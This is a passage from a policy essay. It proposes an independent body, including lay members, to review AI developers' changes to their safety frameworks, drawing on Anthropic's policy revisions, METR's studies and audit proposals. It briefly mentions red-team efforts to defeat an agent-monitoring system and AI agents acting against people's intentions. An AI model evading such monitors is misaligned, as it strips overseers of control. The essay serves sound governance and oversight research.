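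A charter clause would be safer still. A Delaware court held, in a dispute over the shoe company Maxwell, that a charter can restrict the authority directors would otherwise have (the ruling is on Justia). But the clause would need careful drafting. When a charter gives the board's powers to other people, they also take on the board's legal duties, so stockholders might be able to sue lay members. A right to refuse consent to a few defined changes should carry less of this risk than a general power to manage safety. The clause should also exempt changes that the law requires, or a veto could force directors to choose between the charter and the law.

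Anthropic's directors have more freedom to agree to such a clause than most companies' directors. The company is a public benefit corporation, so they may weigh its public mission against stockholders' financial interests, and it has already warned investors that this could mean delaying or abandoning opportunities. But the law lets them favour a veto without requiring it. Amending the charter would probably also need the founders' votes.

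A licence or a statute avoids most of this difficulty, because directors who obey a regulator are not delegating anything. This is a strong reason to give the veto to a public body, even if a company could introduce the weaker powers sooner.

### Which changes should trigger a review

Anthropic has amended its policy eight times, each time making at least one material change. Version 3.2, which gave the LTBT more power over outside reviews, was the only amendment that did nothing but tighten the rules. A body that fully reviewed each of the other seven would have little time for anything else.

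The body therefore needs a quick way to clear small changes. Its staff could look at every draft and recommend approval if they thought the change would not increase risk, and any three members could ask for a full review. Changes that only tightened a rule would take effect at once. Applied to Anthropic's record, this method might have produced about four full reviews in three years.

Once companies learned which changes required review, some might try to avoid it, most obviously by splitting a large change into small ones. Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research shows how small changes can add up, though there is no sign that Anthropic split them on purpose, and it had no reviewer to avoid. In 2025 the lower of two thresholds was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely. GovAI explains that the February 2026 version dropped it and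 kept only the higher one, a model that could compress two years of progress into one. The April and July revisions then made the remaining threshold harder to reach. Somebody who read only the July amendment would not see how far the threshold had moved since the previous summer. The body should therefore compare each draft with both the version it last approved and the one in force a year earlier.

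A company can also call a change a clarification. In March 2025, Anthropic described version 2.1 of its policy on its website as "minor updates" and mentioned a new commitment to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic disclosed in the policy's changelog, but not on the website, that it had dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It sensibly explained that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, but dropping the commitment was not a clarification.

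The company's label should therefore have no legal effect. Reviewers can ask whether the new text would allow any model, release or weaker safeguard that the old text, reasonably read, did not. If it would, the change is material, even if it is only one word long.

Reinterpretation is harder to catch because the text stays the same. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides what the policy means in doubtful cases. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had replaced the tasks its policy named for testing whether a model could act on its own, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Anthropic thought the new tests were better, and they may have been, but a company can use the same freedom to choose an easier test. Companies should have to keep a list of their important interpretations, and the body should be able to treat any of them as an amendment.

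Some safeguards can change without even a new interpretation, and Anthropic generally reports such changes only in its next risk report. Reviewers would need to hear about a weaker safeguard when the company introduces it. The same should apply when the company moves a commitment to a document that is easier to change.

The definition of "material" should also cover changes to who can check the company, because a company can weaken oversight without altering a threshold, a safeguard or who decides. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who had ordinary clearance. Now it has to share them with at least 200 employees, and the rest see a version with a few passages removed. The company wanted to protect very sensitive information as it grew, which is a fair reason. But it relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version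 leaves out too much, so shrinking that group leaves fewer people able to object.

If a company does not submit a material change for review, the penalty can simply be that the old rule still applies. A company that is unsure whether a change is material could ask for a quick ruling first, which would be much less disruptive than finding out after a release that it had broken its own framework.

### A public-interest test

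Reviewers already have several general standards, but none would help much. Anthropic's official purpose is to develop AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A member could cite that purpose to argue for keeping the company's promise to stop, but Anthropic cited much the same purpose when it withdrew the promise. In its risk reports, the company has to explain whether the risks "are justified by corresponding benefits". That standard is a little more precise, but it doesn't address whether the people who benefit are also the ones who bear the risks. The FRONTIER Act, the US bill that would create licensed verifiers, has the same gap.

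A more useful test would be **whether the people who bear the added risk could reasonably accept the change, given the evidence for it and the other options**. Members would decide this by answering five narrower questions, each partly factual and partly a matter of judgement.

| Question | What experts would find | What all members would judge |
|---|---|---|
| What protection is lost? | What the company could now do that it could not do before, and how much likelier or worse this makes serious harm | Whether the loss is large enough to need an exceptional reason |
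| Who bears the added risk? | Which people are more exposed, and who gains from the change | Whether it is fair to expose them |
| What evidence supports the change? | How strong the evidence is, and where experts disagree | How cautious to be about what nobody knows |
| What alternatives exist? | Which ones would work, and what they would cost | Whether the company should pay that cost so that the public does not run the risk |
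| Is the competitive reason true and sufficient? | Whether competitors would really gain, and whether that would increase the overall danger | Whether this excuses the change, even if it is true |

The experts should write and sign their findings before anyone votes. They should give ranges where they are uncertain, record their disagreements, and avoid words such as "acceptable", which would settle the judgement in advance. Lay members could send a finding back with questions but not vote to change it. Then everyone, including the experts, would vote on the judgements, because the experts' opinions about fairness count the same as anyone else's.

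Anthropic's 2025 footnote on theft by insiders shows the difference between questions for experts and questions of judgement. Anthropic defined the "sophisticated" insiders it excluded as people who can get into the systems that handle a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or who can request temporary access. An expert could find out how many employees that covers, how closely the company watches them and what it would cost to guard against them. But a security engineer has no special claim to judge whether the public should have to trust them.

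The separation will never be perfect, because experts who decide which attacks to study also influence what the members worry about. Lay members should therefore be able to request studies of dangers the experts left out. When the evidence has gaps, a company that wants to loosen a protection should have to prove its case, and a factual claim that experts cannot confirm should not count as a reason for doing so.

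### An illustration: the February 2026 rewrite

No body of this kind reviewed Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which withdrew the company's promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. The example below illustrates how the test could have worked, using mainly information that was public.

The rewrite of Anthropic's policy removed detailed protective duties. Under the previous version, if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards or an equivalent in place, it would withdraw the model, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security was ready. The rewrite also turned a future security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing a model, into a recommendation for the whole industry. According to GovAI, radiological and nuclear dangers disappeared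 from the policy without explanation.

The old promise was never absolute. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. The second version extended this to any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The rewrite also kept the existing protections, so the protection the public lost was mostly against future models.

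The risk falls on anyone, in any country, who might be harmed by an attack or by an AI system out of control. Anthropic's employees and investors gain most directly from the freedom to continue developing AI, although everyone might benefit if a careful company stays among the leaders.

Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and newer models arrived before such studies could finish. This is good evidence that the thresholds were hard to measure. It does not show that the company had to drop the duty to stop, since it had been applying the stricter safeguards when in doubt.

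Anthropic also quoted a RAND report as saying that the highest level of security, SL5, is "currently not possible". But the rewrite turned a lower standard, SL4, into a recommendation. An expert reviewer would have asked how close the company was to meeting SL4.

Anthropic could have introduced the new risk reports and, until it needed the escape clause, kept the duty to stop. It could also have kept the duty for some dangers only, or let an outside body decide when competitors had made the duty unworkable. GovAI suggests less burdensome commitments, such as a minimum level of staff or spending for the company's safety goals, and board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level.

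Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. They know the industry well, but they have an interest in believing this. Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The experts could have called this competitive reason plausible but unproven, and the members would still have had to decide whether it was enough to justify easing the restrictions.

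The best case for approval is that the old promise had become misleading. If Anthropic was never going to stop alone, the public was relying on a protection it did not have. The promise also gave the company an incentive to find that its models were not dangerous, because the opposite finding could have forced it to pause. The rewrite also brought gains, including regular reports on models that only employees use and a promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar. GovAI disliked the change at first but became more positive after studying it, partly because its researchers already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused.

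The best case for sending the rewrite back is that Anthropic could have had most of these gains without giving up the promise so soon. Except in two narrow cases, the rewrite offered no way to restore the duty if the competitive situation improved. Other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might now weaken them too, without copying the new reports. The honesty argument is weaker than it seems, because a company can admit that a promise has conditions without removing it.

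A reviewer would have lacked several facts that the public documents do not contain:

- how close Anthropic's unreleased models were to the thresholds, and whether it expected to have to pause soon
- how long a pause would have lasted and what it would have cost
- what the LTBT's trustees advised, and whether any director voted against the change
- which alternatives the company considered and why it rejected them
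- what it knew about its competitors' models and safeguards
- whether investors or large customers had asked for the change
- why radiological and nuclear dangers had gone.

On the public record alone, sending the rewrite back looks better supported than either approval or a veto. The body could have cleared the risk reports and the roadmap of safety goals immediately and asked Anthropic for answers about the rest. A short wait would have done little harm if competitors were not yet forcing the company to act. But the answer depends heavily on facts that are not public. If Anthropic had shown in confidence that it was weeks from a forced pause, and that a much less careful competitor was equally advanced, some members might well have voted to approve.

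### Arguments about the veto

A veto might preserve a bad rule. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help. In 2024 the company concluded that this ability, at the level it had set, did not justify those safeguards, and turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that leads to further testing. If the company was right, a veto would have kept its staff working on unnecessary protections. Specialists can also disagree about whether a change loosens a rule. Anthropic doubled the interval between rounds of tests, for example, which weakened the rule as written but may have improved the tests.

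The usual reply is to narrow the veto. Sahoo and colleagues propose that it should apply only when a case meets conditions set in advance, and that a group should decide, with a right of appeal. Their conditions concern weapons and surveillance, but the idea also suits safety frameworks well. The body could have a veto over removing a duty to stop and over weakening a safeguard already in use. It could send back changes to tests and measurements but not veto them. It should also have a veto over changes to its own powers, because otherwise a company could abolish the review and then change whatever it liked. A veto could lapse after a year unless the members renewed it, so that an outdated rule would not survive through neglect.

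Another worry is that a company will promise less if it cannot take a promise back. This is probably the most serious objection, because promises that a company can withdraw have sometimes worked. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better classifiers, because the policy made them a condition of releasing its models. Anthropic might never have set that condition if it had needed an outsider's permission to change it.

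Companies could reduce this problem by giving their promises an end date or stating in advance what would release them. Anthropic could have promised to stop for two years, or until an independent panel found that a careless competitor had caught up. That would have sounded weaker than its original promise, but people could have relied on it. Legislators could also set a minimum that every framework must meet, so that a cautious company could not respond to the veto by promising almost nothing. Even with both measures, a veto would probably discourage some ambitious commitments, which is a good reason not to apply it to voluntary goals like those in Anthropic's roadmap.

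The remaining objection, which Anthropic used to justify the rewrite, is that one company's restraint may only help its rivals. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's share-sale documents to mean that the company will not slow the most advanced development on its own and expects to lose to its competitors if it fails to use AI to speed up AI research.

Sahoo and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of this problem. Each organisation gains money from showing little restraint, especially when its rivals show a lot, and gains some prestige from showing more. With the numbers they chose, every organisation settles at 15% of full restraint. A veto raises this to the level the rule requires, but they assume the veto binds every organisation equally. The model therefore supports an industry-wide veto but offers little evidence about what would happen if only one company accepted a veto.

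Even for a single company, there are good replies to the argument about rivals. Many protections are too small a burden to change who is ahead, so the argument does not justify removing them. If reviewers accepted it without evidence, companies could also use it to justify almost any weakening, since there is nearly always a competitor who might do worse. And Anthropic decided to hold back new models in November 2026, though nothing in its policy clearly required it to. This suggests that the company did not think every delay would be ruinous, although it is too early to know what its rivals gained.

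These replies do not cover the hardest case, in which there really is a close, careless competitor and the protection is expensive. The members might then have to approve a change that none of them liked. A body overseeing a single company would do best to rely mainly on delay and reconsideration, and keep its veto for a few basic protections. A regulator that could hold every developer to the same rule would have much less reason to approve such a change.

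## What internal evidence the body would need

A company that wants to loosen a safeguard knows far more about the change than anyone who reviews it, including how its unreleased models perform, how often its safeguards have failed and what a delay would cost. Members applying a public-interest test would have to weigh all of this, so they would need an information right, meaning an enforceable entitlement to documents, data, answers or interviews. During 2026, outside experts gained much closer access to leading developers, but mainly to assess models and risk reports rather than changes to safety frameworks.

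### What to ask for

| Evidence | What members could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The draft and a marked-up copy | What the new text would allow that the old text did not |
| The internal case for the change | Whether the directors and the public heard the same reasons |
| Rejected alternatives | Whether the company could have kept the protection at a bearable cost |
| Test results | How close the company's models are to a threshold, and how far to trust the tests |
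| Records of incidents and near misses | Whether the present safeguards work in practice |
| Objections from staff | What worries the people who know the systems best |
| Compliance findings | Whether the company was keeping the old rule before it asked for a new one |
| Commercial forecasts | Whether a release date or a large contract lies behind the change |

The body should ask for documents as they stood when the company made its decision. A paper written for reviewers would be easier to read, but it might leave out an argument that persuaded the directors. Suppose executives told the board that a safeguard would delay a profitable release, and told the public that it was out of date. Both statements could be true, but members of the body who had heard only one could not fairly judge the case for changing the safeguard.

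Test results should include the tests that went badly and those the company abandoned. A safeguard that passed two tests is less reassuring if it failed three others. Near misses matter too, because an attack that failed by luck reveals a weakness just as a successful one does. A company's own account of an incident may leave important questions open. METR's *Updates* lists a July 2026 paper on what outside investigators should establish after an AI agent acts against people's intentions, and what access they might need.

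Compliance findings can reveal a company's motive for proposing a change to its framework. If an auditor found last year that a company was testing its models late, and the company now proposes a longer interval between tests, members should know about both the finding and the proposal.

The body would need a narrower set of commercial forecasts. A company that says a pause would let a rival overtake it should have to show its estimates of the rival's progress and the length of the pause, but not its whole sales plan. Members would also have no use for a model's weights or training details. Asking for less makes it harder for a company to bury an awkward document among thousands of harmless ones. The company should provide an index of the relevant documents, and a named executive should sign a statement that the index is complete.

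### What the public version leaves out

Anthropic's second risk report, published in August 2026, runs to 186 pages (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026), but the public version leaves out important uncertainty about how much AI had sped up the company's research. In that version, Anthropic wrote that the speedup was considerable, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

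The gap between "not yet two" and "plausibly more than two" matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends partly on whether progress has doubled. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

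Anthropic had made that threshold harder to reach on July 8, a week before the date the report covers. A body reviewing the July amendment would have wanted the company's latest estimates of its acceleration, because moving a threshold is more worrying when a company is about to cross it. Anthropic gave a technical reason for the amendment, and nothing public shows that it was trying to avoid the threshold, but an outsider could not check whether it was.

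A report with no redactions can still rest on evidence that readers never see. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR noted that the company had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. Yet the report relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used the models, and it only summarized the results. METR had seen some of this material through other work with Anthropic, but the public could not tell whether the summaries were fair.

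Public reports can also be wrong because the company has missed something. In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its screening classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. ai.rud.is describes the result as a quiet retroactive downgrade of the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks. Raw incident records might not have revealed the gap sooner. But a body considering a change to those safeguards would need to know how long failures tend to go unnoticed, and it could not learn that from a description of how the safeguards are supposed to work.

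### What Anthropic's outside reviewers see

Anthropic requires its external reviewers to have testing experience, which rules out lay people. The requirement is reasonable for people who have to find flaws in such tests, but it means lay members would see the evidence only if they sat on a body entitled to receive it from the reviewers or the company.

Anthropic gives its reviewers a private version of a risk report. It may remove only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights, and it expects such removals to be uncommon. It can divide the report among several specialists as long as each section goes to at least one of them. Reviewers judge whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree and how the company could reduce the risks further. Anthropic expects to spend some time answering their questions,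 but its policy does not entitle them to the data behind the report.

The review comes late in the process. Reviewers get a report within a week of the board and the LTBT receiving it, normally after the company's executives have approved it. Anthropic then asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. It hopes to move towards finishing the review before the board and the trustees consider the report. For a framework change, the review would have to come first, because comments that arrive after the new rule has taken effect cannot help anyone decide whether to adopt it.

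Thirty days may also be too short for a thorough review. METR published its reviews of two sections of the August report about ten and twelve weeks after its release, although METR may not have been working to the policy's timetable. The LTBT had not used its power to demand an outside review of that report when Mowshowitz discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on his blog, thezvi.

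Reviewers must keep confidential details secret, such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic behaved during the review. They must also state whether any redactions affect their disagreements with the company. A reviewing body should have the same freedom, because oversight would put little pressure on a company that could edit its overseers' conclusions.

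The main limitation of the review for this purpose is that the outside expert examines only a finished risk report. The policy gives the expert no right to see a draft amendment, the reasons for it or the alternatives the company rejected. The LTBT's trustees must be told about an amendment in advance, but the policy does not list what evidence they should receive with it.

Other access depends on agreements that companies make case by case. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. They also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote a private report for each company. According to backlist's *METR’s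 first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which confidential evidence METR disclosed in the public report but had no editorial control over the report itself. Because four competitors accepted much the same terms, it is harder for any of them to argue that such access is impossible.

### METR's study of Anthropic's pace

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff and held around fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but had free access to Anthropic's models. The team also saw data on training methods and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, and the company's forecasts for future ones, according to *Die Entwicklung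 der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's text.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

The main evidence was an index that combines scores from many tests. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for that difference: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

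METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, mainly by assisting human researchers. METR based this guess partly on employees' reports of their own productivity and called it substantially uncertain.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wrote that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, published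 on thezvi, notes that the removed material included an analysis of what might slow further progress. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that concerned METR. His argument against publishing the details is strong, but it gives little reason to withhold them from a small body that is bound to secrecy. McCandlish is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Because that officer proposes framework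 changes and interprets the policy, he should not have the final say on what his reviewers may see.

The redactions also make it harder to check whether Anthropic has crossed one of its framework's thresholds. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote that her colleagues had done the study. From reading their report, she thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Under the policy, whether it has done so depends on what Anthropic itself concludes, and McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood. If Anthropic disagreed with Cotra, outsiders would struggle to tell who was right without the missing evidence.

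A reviewing body could not commission a study like this for every amendment. METR needed the equivalent of about six months of one person's work to answer a fairly narrow set of questions, while Anthropic has been amending its policy about every two months. With shorter access, METR might have reached the wrong answer, because its view of what could slow progress changed several times as it received more detailed information. The body would do better with experts who already knew the company when an amendment arrived.

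### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators could fill that role. They are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's offices, systems and staff. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay urging developers to improve their models more slowly. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators with this kind of access as part of its commitment to "pacing the frontier", and OpenAI made a similar promise the same month.

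Anthropic acted on its promise within weeks. In mid-October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that the company had given METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews. The study of Anthropic's pace was a separate project that began well before the promise, so it does not show how the new arrangement works.

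One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour. METR reported on October 22 that they had found several new weaknesses. The work was valuable, but three weeks with one system is much less access than an employee has to the company.

In a follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed five elements that any effective AI law should contain, including independent audits of companies' risk assessments and embedded evaluators with employee-like access. He also wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Mowshowitz welcomed the original promises but argued on his blog, thezvi, that neither company was giving evaluators the full access it had promised. He thought this was because even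 a company with good intentions has intellectual property to protect, which makes open access expensive and annoying.

An evaluator inside the company could notice things about framework changes that no document request would reveal. A researcher might mention over lunch that the company had dropped a difficult test, or that managers were already planning on a rule change they had not yet made. But evaluators who spend every day with a company's staff may come to see its problems as the staff do. They should therefore report directly to the reviewing body and move to a different company after a year or two. The company should not be able to remove an evaluator without giving the body a reason.

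### Proposals for compliance reviews and audits

Researchers had worked out more formal kinds of access before the companies made these promises. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, consider how an outsider could check whether a company follows its own framework. They divide the evidence into structural information about how a company intends to govern itself, procedural information about how it puts those intentions into practice, operational information about how the procedures work day to day, and technical information about the models and systems themselves. They also suggest three levels of ambition for the reviews.

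| Approach | What the reviewer sees | What the public learns | If the company broke its framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | Structural information, such as organisation charts | That a review took place | Nothing has to wait |
| More ambitious | Also procedural information, such as internal reports, and interviews with staff | The overall result | Some actions wait until the company complies in a few key areas |
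| Comprehensive | Also operational and technical information, such as monitoring systems and code | A summary report | Some actions wait until the company complies in key areas |

The minimalist version would be nearly useless to a body reviewing a framework change, because organisation charts don't show why a company wants a weaker safeguard. The middle version would provide much of what lay members need, because internal reports and interviews contain reasons as well as results. The comprehensive version would add technical material that only specialists could use. Under both the middle and comprehensive versions, the company would privately give selected stakeholders, which could include a mixed body, more than it published.

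*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) goes further, proposing that auditors assess whether a company's practices are good enough as well as whether it follows its own rules. It defines four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence an audit can provide. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mostly cover a particular system. Level 1 is the best current practice and the recommended baseline for advanced AI. Level 2, a near-term goal for the leading companies, uses more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines more of the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at Level 4 could auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

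The auditors would have access to records of how a company makes safety decisions, so they could examine the decision to amend a framework. Brundage and colleagues also propose that an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically when its main assumptions stop being true. A material change to the framework would clearly qualify. For example, if an auditor approved a company's security on the assumption that it guarded against theft by employees, and the company then dropped that protection, the company should no longer be able to cite the audit.

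Neither proposal provides for lay people. Under the auditing plan, boards, executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full report, while everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. The public can reasonably leave questions of fact to trustworthy experts, but someone must also decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the plan would give the fullest evidence mainly to the people who run the company.

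### How lay members could use the evidence

Lay members would not have to read code or training data. Juries decide cases about accounting fraud and medical negligence without training in accounting or medicine, though they rely on lawyers from both sides to point out the important evidence. A reviewing body would need its own ways of doing this.

The most basic evidence the body would need is a plain-language briefing by staff who do not work for the company. A briefing on METR's study might read: "Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as before, but the true figure could be 1.3 times or 3 times. AI is probably responsible for most of the change, although METR calls this a guess. METR also saw evidence that it cannot describe in public." Each sentence should cite its source so that a member who doubts it can ask a specialist to check the original.

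Where experts disagree, members should hear each view from someone who holds it. For example, METR's estimate of 1.9 fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models, and there are two explanations for the drop. If Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, some of its recent acceleration may be an illusion. If its models are simply less tuned to the tests, the acceleration may be real. A different specialist could argue for each explanation in front of the members and say what evidence would change their mind. Before that, both specialists should sign a list of the facts they agree on, so that members do not spend time on a dispute about wording.

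Members should also be able to question employees, and to choose which ones. A senior manager can explain why a company wants a change, but the engineer who ran a test knows whether it was any good. Members without technical training could still ask useful questions, such as what the engineer wanted to test but had no time for, what result would have been alarming, and whether anyone had asked for a different conclusion. No manager or company lawyer should attend unless the employee wants one there.

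Sometimes the body will need to commission a test because nobody has the answer yet. Suppose a company proposes to relax its limits on what AI agents may do inside its network, arguing that a new monitoring system will catch any misbehaviour. Before deciding, the members could ask outside specialists to try to get past the monitor. This is realistic: METR did such work at Anthropic in March, and later with partners at OpenAI, taking three weeks each time. Both exercises uncovered new weaknesses. The lay members would contribute by deciding beforehand how high the monitor's failure rate would have to be for them to want to keep the old limits. Otherwise the company could look at the result and then argue that it was good enough.

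Some questions will remain too technical for any of these methods. For example, judging whether an experiment measures a model's real ability to help design a pathogen may take years of specialist training. Lay members would then have to trust the experts' answer, and should concentrate on how confident the experts are and what would happen if they were wrong.

### Who writes the summary

Whoever prepares the briefing has great influence over the decision. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Most people would be alarmed by a briefing that began with this number but reassured by one that began with 1.1, the lowest result from METR's alternative analyses. Both numbers come from the same study, and neither is its main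 finding.

Wording can have the same effect. Anthropic's statement that AI had "not yet" doubled the speed of its research was consistent with its central estimate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A lay member who saw only the company's phrase would probably have assumed the threshold was some way off.

Independent staff reduce this risk but do not remove it. People who choose to work on AI safety may be more worried than most, and people who hope to work for a developer one day may be less worried. The staff also decide which options to present. If a briefing offers only approval or rejection, members may not think of approving a change for only six months.

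Two people with different views could write the briefing together and record any disagreements they could not resolve. The company could request corrections to factual errors, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits, but not changes in emphasis, and members should see every correction it requested. METR did something similar in May 2026, when it published both its original review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report and an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, with an appendix on how the two versions differed (METR 2026). Members could also pick a few sentences from each briefing and have an outside specialist check them against the original documents. The writers would not know in advance which sentences would be checked.

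These precautions take time and add to the reading of people who already have too much. One briefing and one check might be enough for a small change, but two competing briefings would be well worth the effort for a change like the February 2026 rewrite.

### Reports from employees

No audit feasible today can rule out serious deception, so the body would also need to hear from people inside the company who know what the company has left out. Meta's Oversight Board learned much of what it knows about the cross-check programme only after an employee leaked documents. A safe way for employees to report to the body would make such leaks less necessary.

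Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of its policy, anonymously if they wish. They can choose between at least two recipients, the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, staff must be able to take it to a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, to protect people from retaliation and to update the board every quarter on all such reports, whether or not it found them justified. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns.

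These protections are worthwhile, but they cover breaches of the policy, not changes to it. An employee who thinks an amendment is reckless has no breach to report, because the company is allowed to amend its policy. Every recipient the policy names is also part of the company. The reviewing body should have its own channel, open to anyone who believes the company has misled the body or withheld something relevant from it. The employees who can read Anthropic's unredacted risk reports could notice if a briefing left out an important result.

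California's SB 53 bars large developers from punishing certain safety employees for reporting serious dangers to the state's attorney general or federal authorities. It does not protect disclosures to a private reviewing body, which is another reason to give such a body a legal basis. Without that basis, the developer would have to promise by contract that its confidentiality agreements do not cover what employees tell the body, and employees would need the right to enforce that promise themselves.

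Interviews can reveal things that formal complaints do not. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees told reviewers about problems they had not shared with senior management. They also warn that employees may censor themselves. Someone whose savings are in company shares, or who fears that colleagues will guess who spoke, may well say nothing. The body could make it easier to speak openly by routinely interviewing a random sample of the relevant team, so that an invitation would not mark anyone as a critic.

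Employees can be mistaken too. A person on one team may not know that another team has already fixed the problem, and someone who lost an argument may describe the other side's case unfairly. The body should treat an employee's report as a reason to ask the company for particular documents, and should not reject a change because of an accusation it has not checked.

### What could back a right to information

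A right to information does little if a developer would lose less by refusing than by answering. The FRONTIER Act's daily fines for denying access might not deter a large developer just before an important release. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes civil penalties that are tied to a developer's global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations. It proposes them for breaches of a future federal law that would let the government block dangerous models, but legislators could apply the same scale to withholding evidence.

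The simplest sanction is delay, which requires no fine. The time limit for reviewing a framework change would begin only when the body had received everything on its list, and the existing version would apply until the review was over. A company in a hurry would have a strong reason to answer quickly. The body could abuse this by repeatedly asking for one more document, so it should have to make its main request at the start and justify any later ones.

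If a company still refused to provide evidence, members could assume that it would have counted against the change. This would be fair only if the company could have provided the evidence safely. Someone outside the company would have to decide whether secrecy was justified, especially for security details or information that could move a share price.

Deception is harder to address, because the body may not discover it until long after approving a change. If the company is later found to have withheld evidence that could have altered the result, the approval should lapse and the earlier safeguard should return. Restoring the safeguard may not completely undo the change if the company has already released a model under the weaker rule. The executive who signed the index of documents should then face a personal penalty for knowingly leaving something out, as American executives can when they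 knowingly certify false financial reports.

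## Notice, confidentiality, reasons and appeal

Anthropic can publish a framework change as late as the day it takes effect. A body that reviewed changes beforehand would need much earlier notice and firm deadlines. It would also need rules for handling confidential information and a way to correct its own mistakes.

### One change, from notice to decision

Suppose a developer requires an employee to approve every change its AI agents make to its internal systems. The developer now wants to drop this rule because it believes new monitoring software will catch any agent that misbehaves. Dropping the rule would loosen a safeguard, so it would need a full review. The timetable below is illustrative and assumes a standing body whose staff already know the company.

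| Day | Stage | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notice | The company publishes the draft, a marked-up copy and its reasons |
| 7 | Disclosure | Staff confirm that the change needs a full review and that they have the evidence |
| 8–28 | Public comment | Anyone can object or suggest alternatives, while specialists test the monitor |
| 35 | Briefing | Members receive the staff's briefing, and the company can correct its facts |
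| 42 | Hearing | Members question the company and its critics, partly in public |
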